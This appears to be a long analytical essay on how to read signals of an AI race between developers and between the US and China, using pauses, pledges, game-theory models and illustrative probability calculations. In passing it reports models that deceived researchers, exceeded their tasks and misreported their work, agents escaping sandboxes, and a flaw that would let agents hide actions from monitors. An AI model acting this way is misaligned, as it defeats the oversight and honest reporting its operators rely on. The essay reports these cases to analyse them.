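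OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

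| Case | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to the general public | That the public could not use it | Selected partners got access |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of one kind of training | Very little | Its largest planned run went ahead on August 28 |
| Anthropic's training environments | Some higher-risk training | Very little | The pause lasted several weeks, by Anthropic's account |
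| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training its most capable models | Very little | Training resumed on October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | About two to seven weeks of sales | That it never went on sale | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |

The estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra assumes that OpenAI would have launched it in October and that its replacement brings in the same revenue. The actual cost was probably lower, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and had launched two other models, Sol and Luna, a week before the news broke.

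None of the companies bound itself to continue, so each could have ended its pause or released its model at any time without penalty. The lost time is a sunk cost, but a small one in most of these cases.

Outsiders could check very little about the training pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23. A rival that had slowed down in response to the pause could therefore have held back alone for three weeks without knowing it.

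Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them and cut off internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that take more effort. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

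### Other reasons to hold back

Even a developer that was racing would have had its own reasons for most of these actions. A model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, especially for customers who want it to work unattended. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done.

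OpenAI also had legal reasons to pause. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and some of those organizations might sue. Another escape could have increased that number, so a company that cared only about its lead might still have stopped for 11 days to fix its security.

Withholding a model also generates publicity. When Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, it told potential customers and investors that it had built something remarkable. The system card gave outsiders more evidence than the announcement alone would have, but a developer that wanted to impress investors might have published one too.

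If 85% of racing developers and 95% of others would pause for 11 days after an escape, a pause only lowers the probability that a developer is racing from 25% to 23%. Withholding the best available model from the public for months is stronger evidence. If 20% of racing developers and 50% of others would withhold it, the probability falls from 25% to 12%. But a developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so withholding is better evidence of caution about releases than of slower development.

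How a pause ends may be more revealing than how it starts. OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with its own fixes. If internal records showed that it had planned to wait for outside verification but dropped the plan because a rival was about to launch, that would be direct evidence of race intensity. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut is much weaker evidence, since OpenAI may have finished the model then.

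### Pledges to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Anthropic commits to the evaluators on its own. Anthropic did not promise to slow down on its own.

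Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which does not commit his company, xAI, to anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg's answer is probably the most informative of the three. As in the hunting game, even a racing developer has a reason to endorse a general slowdown, but Zuckerberg did not endorse one. Still, he may have been trying to head off regulation, or he may sincerely think each company can judge when to wait.

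A company also risks little by asking for a slowdown that nobody seems likely to impose. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published three days before Amodei's essay, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not pause. A company that called for government limits that week could expect to look responsible and keep its business unchanged, though a company that sincerely wanted limits would have said the same thing.

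Later that month, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. In the paper's model, each lab decides how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable, and it counts only its own share of the expected harm, which is one-quarter if there are four labs. If going faster would earn a lab 3 and add 8 to the total expected harm, the lab weighs its gain of 3 against its share of the harm, which is 2, and speeds up. An audit may reduce the harm by making the lab more careful, but the lab still gains as much from going faster.

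The same paper finds that if labs published all their research immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, because no lab could gain an advantage from a discovery. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Monitoring how much computing labs use for safety would not slow them to that pace, because their discoveries would stay secret.

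### What became of the evaluator pledge

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

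Anthropic thus began to honor the pledge within five weeks, and a false announcement would have been risky because METR could have contradicted it. But Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control in the negotiations over what evaluators could publish. METR and Redwood published findings about OpenAI's internal systems in October, but they had done that work before Altman made his pledge, so the findings do not show that he has kept it.

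SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from developers, but it uses access and model usage that they provide. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from acting. They matter less if METR's job is only to report what it sees, though a team that can lose its access may still be cautious about what it reports.

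METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic on November 5. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the speedup seemed to come from AI. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023.

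This shows that the essay came from a company that was speeding up, but not that Amodei broke his word. He had asked the whole industry to slow down, and METR's data ended about six weeks after his essay, so most of the year it measured came before the appeal. A report of faster progress may also have pleased investors shortly before the company's listing, even if it worried safety researchers.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster. Withholding them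 is a sensible precaution for a company worried about a race, but a company would also do it to protect its lead.

### How quickly rivals would notice cheating

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms can hold each other to a slower pace, even though each would discover the other's cheating only after a delay. Each firm keeps to the slower pace until it sees signs that the other has not, and then it races. A firm that cheats therefore gets a head start until its rival finds out, and then faces an all-out race.

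Suppose the careful pace is half of full speed and carries no risk of disaster. Going at full speed adds 20 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, and a rival going at full speed subtracts 12. Profits then grow by 8% a year if both firms race and by 4% if both are careful.

- If racing carries a yearly risk of disaster below 4%, the extra growth outweighs the danger for both firms, and no agreement to go slower can hold.
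- A firm that speeds up alone gains 10 points of growth. If the risk is above 10%, cheating doesn't pay even if the rival never notices.
- Between 4% and 10%, the agreement holds only if the firms would notice cheating soon enough. If they discount future profits at 25% a year, a risk of 5% requires detection within about ten months, and a risk of 7% within about three years.

Good monitoring would permit a slowdown but not guarantee one, because racing also remains an equilibrium. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) draws a similar lesson from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* in *Import AI 468*. He writes that a slowdown needs some transparency about development, and rivals who can regard each other as trustworthy and rational.

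OpenAI's three-week silence about its restart was short compared with this example. A training run that a company never discloses would be a much greater problem, and embedded evaluators might help detect one if every serious competitor had them.

### Warnings that rivals discount

Restraint often begins with a warning from inside a company that its models have become dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines when such a warning would persuade a competitor. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

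One result is a trap in which both labs set their threshold for acting too high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for a lab, and a safety project that prevents it would mean a loss of 10. A lab without a rival would start the project once the risk exceeded 10%. If a lab that started alone would also lose its place in the race, worth 30, it would wait until the risk exceeded 40%. Two labs that both saw a risk of 30% would do nothing, although each would gain 20 on average if they acted together and kept their places.

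A lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to make the danger look worse, so sharing the evidence may not solve this. The paper finds that selective disclosure can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. For example, a test might raise an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. One alarm from a test chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 6. But if a lab runs five such tests independently and shows its rival only an alarming result, it will have an alarm to show 99% of the time if the danger is real and 41% of the time if it is not, and the ratio falls to about 2.4. A rival that initially put the probability of danger at 20% would raise it to 60% in the first case but only to 38% in the second.

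The rival can discount the warning without suspecting forgery if it thinks the lab may have left out reassuring results. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it. But the leading lab will probably see new dangers first, when its competitors are least able to reproduce them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even a limited disaster would do little to slow a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. A visible accident would be harder to dismiss than a private warning, and the firms would come to expect a worse catastrophe, but each would still want to deploy first. The race would even speed up under some beliefs about the rival. In this model, an accident helps only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as making developers liable for the harm. OpenAI's short pauses fit that prediction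 fairly well, although its accidents were far smaller than the disasters in the paper.

### An experiment on reassurance

Political scientists call it reassurance when a state tries to convince another that it has no hostile aims. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used a game from the political scientist Andrew Kydd to test in a laboratory whether people can build trust by taking risks with each other. Over 18 sessions, 321 people, almost all undergraduates, played the game repeatedly in random pairs, producing 8,046 observations.

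The computer assigned each player a type, either benign or hostile. Players knew their own type, but knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. They played two rounds, with these payoffs in the second.

| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
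| Only this player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

In the second round, a benign player does better by cooperating if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. A hostile player always earns 33 cents more by refusing, but wants the partner to cooperate.

Yoder and Haynes varied the stakes of the first round by multiplying its payoffs by a number from 0.2 to 2. At 0.2, a hostile player could pretend to be benign for about 7 cents and gain up to 67 cents in the second round by fooling the partner. At 2, pretending cost 67 cents, so it could not make a profit. But a benign player who cooperated would also lose 67 cents if the partner refused to. Kydd's theory therefore predicts that trust grows best at intermediate stakes, where cooperation costs too much for most hostile players but not for benign ones.

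The results followed the predicted pattern. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half the players were benign, those shares give likelihood ratios of less than 1.5 and between 5 and 6, respectively. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often at intermediate stakes.

However, they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. The highest cooperation rate was just over 40% across all levels of trust, and 54% when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Where benign players would have gained by cooperating first, they refused 43.4% of the time. In one such case, cooperating would have earned them 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for refusing. Those who refused also guessed their partner's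 type correctly less often (65% of the time) than those who cooperated (79%).

The result may not carry over to executives, who may reason better than students playing for a dollar and can talk to each other, which the players could not. If it does, a pause of a week or two is like a cooperative move at low stakes, which rivals have good reason to discount. A longer pause would be more convincing, but careful developers might be too afraid of losing ground to try it.

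### Why honest reassurance is expensive

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder than making a credible threat. Tying hands does not hurt a leader who intends to fight, because only a bluffer would back down. Most ways to reassure others hurt even an honest state. For example, a state that cuts its army to calm one neighbor also becomes weaker against every other state.

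Commercial developers have the same problem. If Anthropic paused training to reassure OpenAI, it would also fall behind Google, Meta and xAI. The lack of a long pause is therefore weak evidence that a company is racing hard, since a careful company might also decide that a pause would leave it too far behind.

A promise to stay paused would burden an honest developer less than a dishonest one if somebody would punish developers for breaking it. But Yoder points out that voters often prefer leaders who look tough, and cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Shareholders would probably be at least as forgiving of a company that ended its pause early. Observers also have trouble telling why a developer cooperates. One that stops training after a break-in may fear a catastrophe or a lawsuit, and only the fear of a catastrophe suggests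 that it would also pause when no one could sue.

Brundage writes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that proving a project harmless is difficult because the information needed may expose trade secrets or weaken security. He suggests neutral auditors who confirm a claim without revealing the evidence, rewards for whistleblowers who report false claims, and exchanges in which each side reveals a little more as the other does. He also recommends trial runs, modeled on an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. For example, two AI developers could pause the same kind of training for two weeks while one outside team monitored the computing at both companies.

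## Whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence

States are harder to read than companies, because they can act through companies and can make it a crime to reveal what they are doing. China is the most disputed case. People who say China is racing may mean that it competes in AI, that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, or that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States does. They often treat evidence for the first two claims as evidence for the third.

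Hardly anyone disputes that China is competing with the United States in AI. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes it as "mobilizing the power of the state to close the gap". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls for closer scrutiny of the idea of a race to AGI but accepts that the competition is real. Some Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI, at least if their leaders mean what they say. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to pursue it.

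Only the third claim is disputed. Even if it were true, we would still not know how intense the race is, because a state could seek superintelligence and still keep strict safety rules.

### The case against a state race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against the third claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes. He argues that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how China talks about AI or develops it. Rendall and colleagues, who are more cautious, see no secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and write that China is not obviously behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

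China's published plans offer little evidence that it is racing the United States to superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but exploring paths is a weak commitment. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the plan may promise less than the English translation suggests.

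These plans are better evidence than a diplomat's statement, because Chinese officials use them to decide what to support. If the government left its real priority out, most of those officials would support something else. But a government that wanted only a few laboratories to know about a project could instruct them separately.

Chinese leaders may also not expect superintelligence soon. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article in The Wire China by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced AGI was imminent. They thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it.

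In 2024 American and Chinese officials held a closed meeting in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The Chinese officials may not have believed in the danger, but a state racing to superintelligence would also have brushed off talk of limits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap.

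The evidence indicates that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing and that Chinese developers invest much less than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up and companies such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Still, nobody has reported Chinese spending close to the $207 billion that four American companies spent in the third quarter of 2026.

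This case has fewer independent sources than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the chapter and co-wrote both the Wire China article and the study on which Transformer's article is based. Rendall and colleagues quote him, and for their point about secrecy they cite *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which two of the three of them wrote. An observer who counted these as five separate findings would be too confident.

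Transformer's interviews with China specialists add some evidence, though the article's author chose whom to interview. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graham Webster of Stanford University sees little in Chinese debate that resembles the American story of one laboratory bringing humanity into a new era.

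### The case for a state race

The company leaders' ambitions are some evidence for the third claim, because the Chinese state could support their laboratories or take them over. But company leaders in China, like those in America, gain from announcing grand goals. The state may not share their goal of building AGI and could mainly want better factories.

The government has also announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $139 billion) in AI and robotics, less than the four American companies spent in a single quarter. As with the $500 billion announced for Stargate, an observer would need to see contracts and construction before giving the figure much weight.

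Robotics may matter more to whether China is racing than it appears to. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If the Chinese government agreed, it might race by funding robots, and an observer who looked only for enormous data centers would miss it.

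*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also mentions reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned not to travel to the United States, where they might be pressed for secrets or detained as bargaining chips. This shows that Beijing values what they know, but it would probably give the same warning to protect any important industry, especially after Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at American request in 2018.

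A more serious argument is that China spends little because it cannot buy advanced chips. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips. The economist Pinelopi Goldberg said in a Kent Clark Center poll that her own research had convinced her export controls had slowed China down. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it would make no sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips to stake everything on computing.

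Suppose China would buy 100 units of computing power if it were racing to superintelligence and 30 if it wanted only commercial AI. If China could buy freely, purchases of 30 would show that it was not racing. But if export controls cap purchases at 30, China buys 30 either way, and the purchases don't show whether it is racing. Low spending is therefore much weaker evidence that China is not racing than it would be for a country with free access to chips.

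The same shortage makes the lack of centralization more informative. Suppose six companies have five units of chips each, and a training run needs 20. No company could do the run alone, but the government could make it possible by taking over four companies' chips, and export controls could not stop it. A racing state that is short of chips has a strong reason to do this. If China has not, that is evidence against a race, though perhaps only modest evidence. The government may think that several competing laboratories will learn faster than one, and American companies have come this far without the state combining their computing power.

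China's effort to make its own chips, also often cited as evidence of a race, fits long-term industrial policy better than a sprint to superintelligence. A country that feared being cut off would want its own supply, but China has restricted Nvidia chips too, which the economist David Autor, in the same poll, took as proof that it has firmly decided to end its dependence on them. A state that expected superintelligence within a few years would want every good chip it could get now. China is turning some away to help its own manufacturers, which gives up computing today for independence later. Beijing might have other reasons for the restrictions, such as a fear of hidden flaws in American chips, or enough smuggled chips to manage without legal ones.

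### What a state could hide

A racing state might hide its effort, which weakens any argument that China isn't racing based on a lack of evidence. How much weaker the argument becomes depends on the kind of evidence that is missing. In the table, the observer starts with a 25% probability that a state is racing and then finds no sign of it.

| What the observer fails to find | If a racing state would not hide | If it is equally likely to hide or not | If it would certainly hide |
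|---|---|---|---|
| A public target for superintelligence | 3% | 15% | 24% |
| A very large state training site | 4% | 9% | 14% |

The inputs are invented. A state racing openly publishes a target 90% of the time and has a visible site 90% of the time. A state racing in secret publishes a target 10% of the time, but its site is visible 60% of the time because a site is harder to conceal. A state that is not racing would seem to publish a target 5% of the time and have a visible site 20% of the time. If a racing state would certainly hide, the absence of a target barely changes the probability that the state is racing, while the absence of a visible site lowers it by almost half.

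A large training project needs electricity, buildings, chips and experienced staff. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence could estimate the energy that Chinese data centers consume from grid data, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important researchers and organizations. But these methods would mostly reveal how much computing power China has. Outsiders looking at a data center cannot tell whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a secret model, so the state could hide a project inside a commercial site.

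Figures for computing power inside China may also miss some of what Chinese companies use abroad. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Those chips may support the companies' ambitions, but a foreign data center would be a risky place for a secret state project.

Secrecy can leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese AI laboratories have so far done nearly the opposite. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release leading models that anyone can download, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect the government to keep supporting these releases because they bring China influence. If the state were racing to build superintelligence,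 it would probably not let its best laboratories release so much, unless it was doing that work elsewhere.

Hiding a superintelligence project may also get easier. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and grid data would then be much less useful for detecting such projects.

None of this justifies assuming the worst whenever evidence is missing. If analysts treated all missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment, nothing they observed could count against the claim that China is racing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also notes evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI progress, much as the United States once overestimated the Soviet missile arsenal.

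### The talks of 2026

After the meeting in Switzerland, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, officials told the Los Angeles Times. At a summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents.

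The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesman then called the talks between the two countries the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The spokesman's wording fits the idea that Beijing thinks less about superintelligence than Washington does, but China would also choose this wording if it were racing and wanted to seem uninterested.

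On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports. Both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

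An incident channel is weak evidence against a race, because racing states also want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He reasons that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

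The next steps could be more informative. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Sharing them would reveal weaknesses to a rival, so a racing state would be more reluctant to do it.

The talks also affect how much weight older evidence deserves. In 2024 and 2025, one good reason to think China was not racing was that its officials and advisers did not take very powerful AI seriously. If Mythos changed their minds, that reason is weaker now. An alarmed government may want an agreement, or it may decide that it must not come second. This is the type shift that Patell and Guest describe, and it makes Chinese advisers' views from 2025 an uncertain guide to what Beijing wants at the end of 2026.

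### The same test applied to Washington

American politicians talk about a race far more openly. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Abiri quotes senators from both parties saying at the same hearing that America had to beat China or wanted to win.

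Yet in December 2025 the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, a decision that McGuire and others discussed at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day. A state racing China to superintelligence would rarely sell China the equipment it most needs. Suppose that, based on the speeches, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington is racing. If 10% of racing states and 40% of others would approve such a sale, the observer should lower that estimate to 20%. Rendall and colleagues conclude from this and other relaxations of the export controls that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

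Policy has since moved in both directions. On November 16, 2026, the administration announced the rule against Chinese use of chips in other countries, which requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But Trump has reportedly put off tougher limits. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him as saying that nobody would want to insult China just before a visit. He also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Because officials disagree, it may be a mistake to treat the United States as a single type, and the same may be true of China.

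On safety, Washington looks more like it is racing. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. That reason nearly fits the definition of race intensity, although he might oppose such rules even without a rival.

A small piece of similar evidence comes from China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. If that is right, American race talk was already weakening the case for safety in China, whether or not the Chinese state was aiming at superintelligence. But this is one person's remark, and it does not show that the government dropped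 any rule.

Observers should judge both countries by the same standard. If they explain the H200 sales as ordinary commercial policy, they should be equally ready to explain Chinese chip factories as ordinary industrial policy.

### What would change the assessment

As of November 2026, the Chinese state is probably not racing to superintelligence. The main evidence is that it has left scarce chips spread across competing companies and lets its best laboratories publish their models. This judgment could easily be wrong, because it relies on what outsiders can see and Beijing's beliefs may have changed recently. The table lists some observations that should change the judgment.

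| Observation | Effect on the claim of a state race | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes chips from several companies for one project | Much more likely | A shared facility for universities |
| Leading laboratories all stop releasing models and papers | More likely | They want to charge for their models |
| Top researchers move to an employer that nobody will name | More likely | Military work on narrower systems |
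| Regulators exempt advanced models from safety rules and cite the United States | More likely, and direct evidence of race intensity | Lobbying by developers |
| Chinese companies leave American chips unbought when both governments allow the sale | Less likely | Smuggled or rented chips are enough |
| China sends the United States prompt reports of serious AI incidents | Less likely | Fear of an accidental war |

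H200 sales could help test whether China is racing, because they loosen the limit on chip supply that made its low spending hard to interpret. If China bought as many H200s as it could and put them in one place, both the spending and the centralization would point to a race. If it allowed the purchases but the chips went to dozens of companies that sell shopping assistants and factory software, the case against a race would be stronger.

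## How misread indicators change the choice of strategy

Governments, funders and researchers who misjudge the race may choose the wrong way to deal with superintelligence. If they think the race is mild, they may hope to stop or delay superintelligence by agreement. If they think it is intense, they may give up on prevention and put their effort into alignment or winning.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium in one country would give China an enormous advantage. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the think tank cited the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.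 It used one company's announcement to argue about what a state should do, but that announcement is weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends.

### Counting one source ten times

Hype can enter an estimate through repetition. Suppose an observer thinks the race is equally likely to be intense or mild, and then hears ten people say it is intense. Each statement is 1.2 times as likely if the race is intense as if it is mild. (These numbers, and those in the strategy examples that follow, are illustrative.)

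If the ten people reached their views independently, the observer multiplies the odds by 1.2 ten times. The odds become 6.2 to 1, and the probability of an intense race is 86%. But if nine of them are repeating the tenth, the observer has only one piece of evidence and multiplies the odds by 1.2 only once. The odds become 1.2 to 1, and the probability is 55%.

| Independent sources behind the ten claims | Combined likelihood ratio (illustrative) | Probability that the race is intense |
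|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% |

Real claims usually fall between these extremes. For instance, the comments from OpenAI and Google that Abiri quotes answered the same White House request. The title of the AI Action Plan that followed also refers to a race, and *Against racing to AGI* cites the plan as evidence that political actors want to race. The administration might have chosen that title without any company's help. Still, an observer who counted the two comments, the plan and an article about the plan as four separate findings would probably count some evidence more than once.

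A person who repeats a claim adds evidence if they have checked it. A senator who has read classified intelligence about Chinese data centers, for example, may know something that an executive who testified doesn't.

An observer can also give each claim too much weight. In the earlier example of companies testifying to senators, the likelihood ratio was only about 1.06, because most companies would talk about a rival anyway. Ten independent claims of that kind would raise the probability from 50% to only 64%. Denials need the same care. For example, several of the publications that argue against a Chinese state race share authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

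### From an estimate to a choice

Suppose that prevention would succeed with probability 0.6 in a mild race and 0.1 in an intense one, and that alignment would succeed with probability 0.3 in a mild race and 0.25 in an intense one. If *p* is the probability that the race is intense, the overall chances of success are:

prevention: 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

alignment: 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.25*p* = 0.3 − 0.05*p*

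The two strategies are equally likely to succeed when 0.45*p* = 0.3, so prevention is the better choice below *p* = 67% and alignment is better above it. An observer who correctly treats the ten claims as one source estimates *p* at 55%, which gives prevention a 33% chance of success and alignment 27%. An observer who treats them as independent estimates *p* at 86% and so puts prevention at 17% and alignment at 26%. Double counting is therefore enough to make this observer choose alignment when prevention is better. Three independent sources would not have changed the choice, but four would have been just enough to change it.

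If alignment's chance in an intense race is 0.05 instead of 0.25, its overall chance becomes 0.3 − 0.25*p*, which is half of prevention's. Prevention is then better at every estimate of *p*, so the double counting does not change the choice.

The effect reverses if prevention's chances are 0.4 and 0.1 and alignment's are 0.5 and 0.05. The choice still changes at 67%, but a higher estimate now favors prevention.

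| Illustrative case | Prevention (mild, intense) | Alignment (mild, intense) | Better at 55% | Better at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment survives an intense race | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.25 | Prevention | Alignment |
| Alignment fails in an intense race | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.05 | Prevention | Prevention |
| Alignment starts ahead but fails | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.05 | Alignment | Prevention |

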